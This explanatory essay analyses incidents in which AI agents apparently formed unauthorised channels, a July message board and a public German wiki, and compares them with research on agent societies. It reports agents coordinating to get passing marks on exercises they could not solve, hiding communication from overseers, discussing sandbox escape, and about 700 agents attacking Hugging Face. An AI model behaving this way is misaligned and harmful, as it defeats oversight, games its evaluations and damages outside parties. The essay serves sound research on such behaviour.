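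OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on computer security exercises. The people who wrote them estimated that 30–40% of the exercises had no solution of the required kind. Agents stuck on such an exercise looked for help and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its exercise, worked out that it could leave messages there and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days.

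They soon adopted conventions for sharing it:

| Convention | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Starting messages with "zz" | Moved them to the top of the list | Agents used it consistently |
| Fixed names, often based on an agent's exercise | Let agents reply to one another | Each name usually meant one agent, with some mix-ups |
| Personal mailboxes | Kept replies out of the crowded main list | Two agents invented them separately, then others copied them |
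| HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" | Stopped agents from disturbing shared work | Many agents complied, but some didn't |
| Digital signatures | Proved who had sent a message | 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages |

### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger compute budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the part in brackets). PHASEONE10841 sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. PHASEONE[big] wrote in its reasoning, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", and began handing out work.

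PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a fifth of all those on the board on 9 July. Its share fell to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

Most of the work aimed to get a passing mark on exercises that had no solution. Some teams each looked for a different way to do this, while others built tools for everybody. Agents with the same exercise also formed "exact task teams". One project tried to predict when the agents' computers would restart. An agent announced a pattern from very little data, and others quickly disproved it.

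The clearest sacrifices came from agents that risked their own exercise to run an experiment for the group. Some agreed because of a mistaken belief. Agents on the board had quickly found a way to work out the expected answer to any exercise, but they thought a marking program would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had seen the answer early. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had picked up the idea from a paper about the exercises and confirmed it to one another. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, points out that their agreement grew while the evidence for it did not, and that signatures could show who had made a claim but not whether it was true.

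PHASEONE[big] often appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its exercise, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed the volunteer to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would help hundreds. The volunteer seems to have given in, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. Another volunteer still had a very large budget, but agreed because it reasoned that its chances were "maybe already near zero".

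Another agent, 49903, made the opposite choice. It had invented a kind of experiment that would report back to the board after an agent had finished and shut down. Shortly before its own turn, it estimated that its version might carry a risk of more than 20% and would help in fewer than 5% of cases, so it deleted that version. These agents were weighing what they stood to lose, though Wijk and colleagues describe only a handful of cases in detail. Recruiters looked for agents with little to lose.

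By the definition used here, the board contained at least one coalition. An agent that has shut down can't learn from its own marking, but the agents still running can, so only agents acting together could get this information. The gain was small compared with the effort. By 13 July, the agents had learned some details of how the marking worked but had found no general way to pass, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much the coordination had helped.

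### Takeovers, quarrels and refusals

In one team, an agent called B "owned" a shared file, so only B was allowed to change it. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up how the team had dealt with an earlier absence, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and agreed to make no changes for the time being.

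Other agents treated the rules more casually. One announced that it would take a risky step unless somebody vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds. Another found its team's work overwritten despite its HOLD. It suspected a "reckless or malign" agent, according to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, and planned to restore the work and post a VETO. Impersonation was also a problem, since anyone could post under any name. The signatures appeared on 13 July, after an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action it hadn't intended.

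HOLD and VETO are better candidates for collective rules than the tax in Altera's Minecraft towns. One agent kept to a HOLD after noticing that many others ignored it, and the overwritten agent reacted to a violation. But nobody has counted how often agents obeyed these rules or how often anyone objected to violations.

The largest joint effort began on 11 July, when agents switched from their separate projects to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined.

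The investigators' AI analysts tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive. Ninety-seven wanted information about the marking program or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The tags, which Wijk and colleagues didn't check closely, suggest that most agents joined because they expected to benefit themselves. Even so, agents often shared discoveries that were no use for their own exercise. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing.

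Few agents stayed out of the group's activity. One judged another agent's activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another continued with the attack but refused to delete or restart the company's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO", and dropped the idea on ethical grounds. Simon adds that a handful of agents considered alerting a person but none did, and that refusals seldom changed what the group did.

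At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the AI analysts had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside cause. The board then became much quieter, so it's impossible to say whether the group would have held together or split. Some of the group's conventions outlived it, as a later set of agents found the board and also began signing messages.

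### The wiki episode

Earlier in the year, agents answering research questions under time pressure had used a dormant German programming wiki in a similar way, leaving answers there for one another. The public learned of this only on 4 September, when four independent researchers published their findings. Murtuza's first test for coordination gave a misleading result on this wiki's edit log.

It is unclear how many agents took part. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) estimates that roughly a thousand agents wrote the 14,591 edits in an incomplete archive, which appear under 3,103 names. By that estimate, counting names would overstate the number of agents about threefold.

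Willison's timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) shows how the group grew and reacted to the wiki's human moderator:

- **11 May:** agents post test links on another wiki.
- **24 May:** they start posting lists of links on the German wiki.
- **2 June:** the moderator notices and cleans up.
- **16 June:** activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits in the following week.
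- **19 June:** agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they create backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". One posts a notice saying where to look if the page vanishes.
- **22 June:** activity stops, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

How the agents settled on this wiki is unknown. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look. The agents also used other sites, and volunteers kept finding more of them after the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had "tried a variety of venues".

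Agents working on the same questions started up to 16 hours apart, so the early ones could leave answers for the late ones. Lütje found that the first report of an item appeared a median of 3.4 hours before a later group reached that item. This is an upper limit on the head start, because the late agents may not have read the report.

The agents' message formats became uniform within a day. Agents proposed four naming schemes, all of which failed within hours. The format that lasted combined four elements that every agent already had in its prompt. Lütje compares this to a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. For example, two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the clock.

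Lütje found no reliable sign that the coordination helped. He used an uncertain model to sort the names into 907 groups, or "cohorts". In the 510 cohorts whose progress he could follow, those that coordinated more didn't reliably get further through their questions. He couldn't see whether their answers were correct, and so few of them could be shown to have received an answer in advance that he might have missed a real benefit.

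### Groups that form in disasters

Simon, who works at Microsoft and used to study communication in emergencies, compares both episodes to the way people improvise groups in disasters. When phones and official channels fail, people gather on whatever still works. Strangers form groups, invent rules and make some sacrifices to help one another, and the groups dissolve when the emergency ends. During the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, for example, people on Twitter started with competing hashtags and settled on one.

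Much of this matches the July board, where strangers gathered within hours, agreed on signals, found coordinators and volunteered for costly experiments. The wiki fits less well, since Simon finds no documented leaders or self-sacrifice there. He also notes that a human crowd's hashtags express solidarity, while the agents' conventions seem to have served only to coordinate. Another weakness of the comparison is that disaster victims lose a channel they used to have, whereas these agents never had a permitted one.

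Simon uses the comparison to explain why the July board differed so much from Moltbook, where interaction was thin. Moltbook's agents had no task that depended on their talking to one another, while those on the July board had a hard task and a stake in the result. He concludes that agents do more than imitate social life when they share a pressing task with consequences.

The explanation is plausible, but the two cases differ in other ways. Most of Moltbook's agents were active for only minutes, and people could tell them what to post. Many agents on the July board ran continuously for days on a model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Any of these differences could have produced closer cooperation on the July board even without a shared task.

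The pressure of an unsolvable exercise also wasn't enough by itself to make agents use the board. If OpenAI started even 20,000 agents and spread the unsolvable exercises evenly, at least 6,000 of them faced one, yet only about 1,200 used the board. Many of the others may never have found it or may have run out of budget first. Simon himself cites Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by pooling what they know. The agents tested on it talked a great deal but failed to combine their information, and groups of 50 or more solved none of the hardest tasks.

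### Copies of one model

About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model. Copies of one model may have the same ideas when they face similar problems. When PHASEONE10841 started its board, it didn't know that other agents had been running a different one for five hours. The first known mailbox stayed empty, and five hours later an agent that had apparently not seen it invented mailboxes again. Agents also understood cryptic messages that would have baffled an outsider. The wiki's shared format could have arisen in the same way, since every agent's prompt contained the same elements.

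Some conventions clearly spread by copying. Seven minutes after one agent created a mailbox on the July board, another inspected it, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own. There is no such proof of copying on the wiki. Among newcomers who could have picked up the shared format, 40.2% of those who used it had earlier requested pages containing it, compared with 31.7% of those who didn't. Lütje first took this as evidence of copying but withdrew the claim, because the difference could come from which pages the agents chose to request.

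Similarity also can't easily explain the division of labour, because on its own it leads to duplicate work, which PHASEONE[big] complained about. The agents had different budgets and positions, and through messages they took on roles that reflected those differences. Agents with a lot of computation left became coordinators, and those near the end of their budgets became test subjects.

Training is a stronger alternative to the disaster explanation. According to Simon, OpenAI suggests that the agents' tendency to open unauthorised channels carried over from training in which several agents worked together. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with others in certain cases, which might explain why they treated strangers' requests as instructions. Agents trained this way might help anyone who asked, even without an emergency.

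An experiment could test whether pressure or training drives the cooperation. Researchers could give the same model a permitted message board, with solvable exercises in half of the runs and impossible ones in the rest. Agents with solvable exercises should mostly ignore the board if pressure is the cause, but should still accept assignments and risk their own results for unfamiliar agents if training is. Repeating the test with a model that had never trained alongside other agents would show how much the behaviour depends on OpenAI's training methods.

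## Role-play or strategy: the cases compared

The agents on the July message board had no personas, but they may still have been repeating a pattern from their training, so the question of whether they were role-playing or acting strategically matters even there. Each explanation is an argument with several steps, and most experiments test only one or two of those steps.

### The two explanations

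The role-play explanation extends Shanahan and colleagues' account of chatbots to groups:

1. The prompts in agent societies resemble the openings of stories about guilds, parties and rebellions, which the model knows from its training text.
2. An agent therefore says and does what a member of such a group would say and do in the story.
3. So reports of factions and alliances need no other explanation.

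The last step is the weakest, because a model that can produce a rebellion from stories alone may still be responding to what its neighbours do.

The strategic explanation has different premises:

1. An agent's prompt contains information about what it can gain or lose and about what others have done.
2. Its choices depend on this information, so it would act differently if the information were different.
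3. Its choices change in a direction that benefits the agent or its group, as when it leaves a partner that cheats.
4. So the membership of a group, and how long it lasts, depend on what the members get out of it.

This argument can fail at its first step, as it did in Wu and Xiao's population of 64 agents, where the agents that could have punished selfish behaviour never learned of it. The third step can fail too. Chen's agents copied how they had seen their own group behave, even when the group favoured outsiders. They were responding to others, but it's hard to see what they gained.

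Both explanations can also be partly right. An agent may found a guild because villages in stories have guilds, then leave it when the guildmaster steals the dues.

### Six tests

| Test | What role-play predicts | What strategy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Costly acts | Agents pay if their character would, however little they get back | Agents pay only while the group is worth the price |
| Changed payoffs | Agents stay on the same side | Agents switch when another side pays better |
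| New labels or an unfamiliar setting | Groups fade when the setting stops resembling a known story | Groups stay the same if the payoffs do |
| Ablation | Groups survive without memory, because the prompt supplies the story | Groups weaken when agents can't remember who helped them |
| Repeated runs | The same kinds of group appear, with members that vary by chance | Agents with the most to gain from each other team up each time |
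| Words and deeds | Declarations are more common than action | Actions follow interests, whatever the agents have declared |

None of these tests is decisive on its own. One costly sacrifice, for example, fits both explanations.

Chen ran versions of all six tests, and the results don't all support the same conclusion. Agents favoured their own group far less once they could keep points for themselves, which suggests that much of the favouritism had been role-play. But after ten rounds, favouritism returned even though giving points now meant keeping fewer. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, this shared history added 3.5 to 8 points to the gap between the agent's own group and the other.

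Chen then hid the group labels and gave the two possible recipients new names. Favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models, so the agents had been recognising individuals. With labels visible, new names made little difference. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted on the nine stronger models under every wording.

Chen added a neutral third team and wrote records in which another team persecuted the agent's own. No GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agent said that it would leave its team, but all of them left when they could do so by giving up three of their ten points. Across all the models, most agents that left joined the neutral team. This supports the view that the agents were acting strategically, although an agent playing a persecuted character might also flee.

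It isn't always obvious which choice is strategic. Chen gave agents a free chance to move to a richer group, and on eight models none accepted. On most models, staying was probably the better choice because established members then gave far more to one another than to newcomers, so the refusals need not reflect blind loyalty.

### An example with 100 gifts

Suppose 20 agents declare two factions of ten and make 100 gifts of bread, 60 of them inside a faction. Each agent has 19 possible recipients, nine of them in its own faction, so random giving would put about 47 gifts inside. If every gift were an independent random choice, the standard deviation would be √(100 × 9/19 × 10/19) ≈ 5. So

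z = (60 − 47.4) / 5 ≈ 2.5

Chance would produce a result this high less than 1% of the time, so the factions appear to be real.

The calculation fails if the gifts aren't independent. Suppose Ada and Ben, two friends in the same faction, exchange 30 of the gifts. Of the other 70 gifts, 30 (43%) stay inside a faction, which is slightly less than chance. The z-score is still 2.5, because the formula uses only the totals.

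The label permutation described earlier avoids this mistake because it shuffles the faction labels and leaves every gift in place. Ada and Ben land in the same faction in 47% of the shuffles, and when they do, all 30 of their gifts count as inside. If the other 70 gifts link 70 different pairs, about 40% of the shuffles produce 60 or more inside gifts, so the result is not evidence of factions.

The permutation test can also give stronger evidence than the formula. If the 100 gifts had linked 100 different pairs, with every agent involved in ten, the shuffled counts would have a standard deviation of only about 3.6, and the same 60 gifts would be 3.5 standard deviations above chance.

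A permutation test still can't rule out every other cause, such as agents giving to whoever lives nearby. Agents may also have declared their factions after becoming friends, in which case the gifts led to the faction labels rather than the other way around.

A real surplus of gifts inside factions would also not show whether the agents were role-playing or acting strategically. To test this, the experimenters could make outsiders return two loaves for every loaf they receive and insiders return none. Agents playing loyal characters should still make about 60 gifts inside their factions, while strategic agents should start giving mostly to outsiders.

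### The cases side by side

The table applies the six tests to the main cases. A case passes a test if the reported group behaviour survived it or changed as strategy predicts. Any test missing from a case's last two columns was not run on that case.

| Case | Agents | What designers or owners supplied | Evidence | Controls | Runs | Passed | Failed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Sid* | Up to 500 | Friendly prompts, tax law, votes, priests | Opinions, tax payments, keywords | Frozen law, modules removed | Four per type of tax campaign, one with 500 agents | Ablation; repeated runs and words and deeds (taxes only) | Costly acts (unclear what the tax cost agents) |
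| *Artificial Leviathan* | 5–15 | Permanent submission, Hobbesian prompts | Robberies, submissions, trades | Memory, traits and group size varied | 85 | Repeated runs; ablation (memory) | None |
| Rehm's fishery | 5 | Lawmaking, votes, starvation | Votes, catches | Groups without laws, one law under different conditions | 40 per setting | Changed payoffs | Repeated runs (uncertain benefit of laws); words and deeds |
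| *TerraLingua* | 20 at the start | Food, theft, gifts, notes, dominance scores | A model's tags on messages | Seven altered versions | Five per version | None | Changed payoffs (plenty came with longer memory); ablation; repeated runs (no figures for coalitions) |
| Emergence World | 10 per town | Roles, votes, tools for violence, energy needs | Logged actions, votes | Same town with other models | Several, with figures from one per town | None | Repeated runs; words and deeds (one confirmed vote trade, about 25 offers) |
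| Alisch and colleagues | 50 | Personas, three platforms | Lasting contact | Shuffled partners, swapped memories | Ten, plus other models and personas | Repeated runs (a few pairs) | Repeated runs with another model; ablation (agents kept more partners with only the public feed) |
| Del Giudice and colleagues | 9–25 | Labels, votes, two messages a round | Votes | Hidden, shuffled and neutral labels | 50 per setting | New labels; ablation; repeated runs | None |
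| Chen | 8–18 | Group names, points to share | Points given, kept or paid | Hidden labels, new names, invented records | 4–8 societies per setting | Costly acts; changed payoffs; ablation; repeated runs | New wording (smaller models); words and deeds |
| Chirper | About 70,000 | People's descriptions, suggested accounts | Follows, posts | Random networks | One | None | None |
| Moltbook | About 56,000 that posted | Site instructions, owners' prompts | Comments, posts | Random networks, an accidental outage | One | None | Words and deeds (converts rarely recruited) |
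| July message board | About 1,200 | Exercises, training, but no board | Messages, reasoning, actions | None | One | Costly acts (a handful) | Words and deeds (some agents ignored HOLD and VETO) |
| German wiki | Roughly 1,000 | Timed research questions, but no wiki | Edits | Shuffled names | One | None | None |

A mismatch between what agents say and what they do can be a sign of strategy. Rehm's agents often voted against their own exile laws when they would be the ones removed, as self-interested agents would. On Moltbook, the mismatch suggests role-play instead, because agents adopted the language of a religion without doing what it required.

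In most cases, the controls are best where the researchers created the groups and weakest where the agents formed their own. Del Giudice and Chen assigned every agent a label, so they could shuffle or hide the labels. Agents on the July board formed their own teams, but nobody could rerun the board. Rehm's fishery comes closest to combining strong controls with self-formed groups, since agents could form any majority and Rehm varied the payoffs. But the majority that would have gained most from expelling others almost never formed.

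The cases also differ in what agents could lose. An agent in *TerraLingua* can starve, while an agent on Chirper loses nothing by following an account. The number of runs varies too. Alisch and colleagues criticize findings about freely interacting agents for often coming from single runs, and cite Smallville and *Project Sid* as examples. The criticism is fair for *Project Sid*'s 500-agent world, but less so for its tax experiment.

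### The critics

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that convincing talk is poor evidence of realistic behaviour. An agent playing a voter can give sensible reasons for its vote while reaching it in a way that no voter would. Li and Tao say that many researchers publish a few selected transcripts and report little about how results vary between runs. They also stress that rules, recommendation systems and the order in which agents act can determine the outcome, so it is a mistake to attribute the whole outcome to conversation. The permanent submission rule in *Artificial Leviathan* is a good example of a rule with this kind of influence.

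Their paper is an argument with no new experiment, and it is about simulations that stand in for people. The criticism applies directly to *Can We Fix Social Media?*, which draws conclusions about human platforms. It matters less for the July board, where the question is what the agents themselves did.

*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) argues that making agents useful in a simulation can also mean scripting them. Its thought experiment starts from a standard model of how new products spread, in which people adopt a product because of advertising or because their neighbours have adopted it. It then imagines replacing these people with 100 language-model agents, including Novy, a technology enthusiast, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist.

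Novy and Stony talk once per simulated year. Without instructions, they may chat about the weather, so the designer has to tell them to discuss the product and decide within a few rounds. The designer could also tell them to adopt it once enough friends have, but then they wouldn't need to talk. Zeng and colleagues conclude that "modelling decisions" turn into "staging decisions". They think such agents work best where roles are stable, the exact language matters, and the aim isn't to explain large-scale patterns. Those conditions would exclude most of the cases in the table.

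Groups of agents are also too agreeable. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models hold group chats with two to eight participants and compared these chats with human ones. The models' messages were more positive and more alike, and the first topic raised dominated the rest of the conversation. Preference data used to train chatbots also favoured positive and repetitive answers, which may be part of the cause.

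Messages were most similar in conversations on debate topics, where one would expect opposing camps. This doesn't show that the agents agreed, because the researchers measured similarity of meaning, and two opponents arguing about the same law will use much the same words.

Agreeable agents avoid quarrels, so they will form fewer hostile camps than people would. They will also accept almost any proposed alliance, which inflates counts based on declarations, such as the "coalition formed" tags in *TerraLingua*. Agreeableness can't explain the groups that did split, since Del Giudice's agents divided into camps even though they shared a goal.

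In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found that a group of LLM agents can behave like a group of people even when its members don't behave like individual people. They used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which participants on a network chose each round to cooperate with their neighbours or defect. A participant earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour by cooperating or 10 by defecting, and nothing from a neighbour that defected.

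The researchers tried nine models and continued with the one closest to the human average, a Llama 4 model. As with people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, individual cooperation rates varied more among people (standard deviation 0.17) than among agents (0.07). Agents also responded differently to their neighbours' choices. The gap in variation nearly disappeared on a network where some participants had many more neighbours than others (0.16 against 0.15), so it depends partly on the setting. The match in averages is less impressive because the researchers chose the closest of nine models.

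The same lack of variety appears in the wider literature. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fewer than half checked how much behaviour varied between agents, and most of those that did found less variation than among people. They describe the typical agent as an "average persona". Near-identical agents have little to divide them into factions except the labels or personas that the designers add.

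### The replies

One reply to the role-play explanation is that human factions follow inherited scripts too. People who start a political party usually copy its committees, slogans and membership cards from older parties, and the party is still real. So a group of agents can be a faction even if the idea of forming one came from training data.

This reply shows that we can't rule out a faction just because the model learned the behavior from stories. But it doesn't show that any particular group of agents is a faction. Party members also pay dues, keep voting together when it's inconvenient, and sometimes leave, and we need the same evidence for agents. Chen's experiment with invented records is good evidence that the agents weren't reciting the textbook account of group bias, although they could have learned another script, such as "do what your group does".

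The reply also doesn't help researchers who want to learn about people. Agents and humans may both follow scripts, but not the same ones, and Ferraz de Arruda's results suggest that they follow them differently. Wu and colleagues offer a better defence, that some collective patterns don't depend on realistic individuals. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic model, simple rules about acceptable neighbours produce segregated neighbourhoods, and a version with language models also produced them. Wu and colleagues recommend limiting claims to such broad patterns when agents vary too little. Even broad claims about lasting alliances may not be justified, because in the fifty-agent worlds the number of lasting partners per agent depended heavily on the model.

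Another reply is that role-play has real effects when it moves resources or votes. In Del Giudice's games, groups failed more often once labels were visible, whatever the reason for the split. The company that the July agents attacked faced the same security breach whether the agents were pursuing a goal or repeating a habit from training.

This is a strong argument for taking such behaviour seriously, but it applies only where the consequences matter to someone outside the simulation. Nobody outside *TerraLingua* loses anything when one agent steals another's energy. The argument also does not settle whether the agents formed a coalition, since many agents playing the same role can do damage without gaining anything from one another.

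The cause still matters for preventing the damage. If a label prompts agents to act out a rivalry, hiding the label should be enough, as it was in Del Giudice's games. Hiding labels would probably have done little on the July board, where agents gathered around exercises they couldn't solve. Removing the impossible exercises would have been a better first step, unless the agents had learned in training to help any agent that asked.
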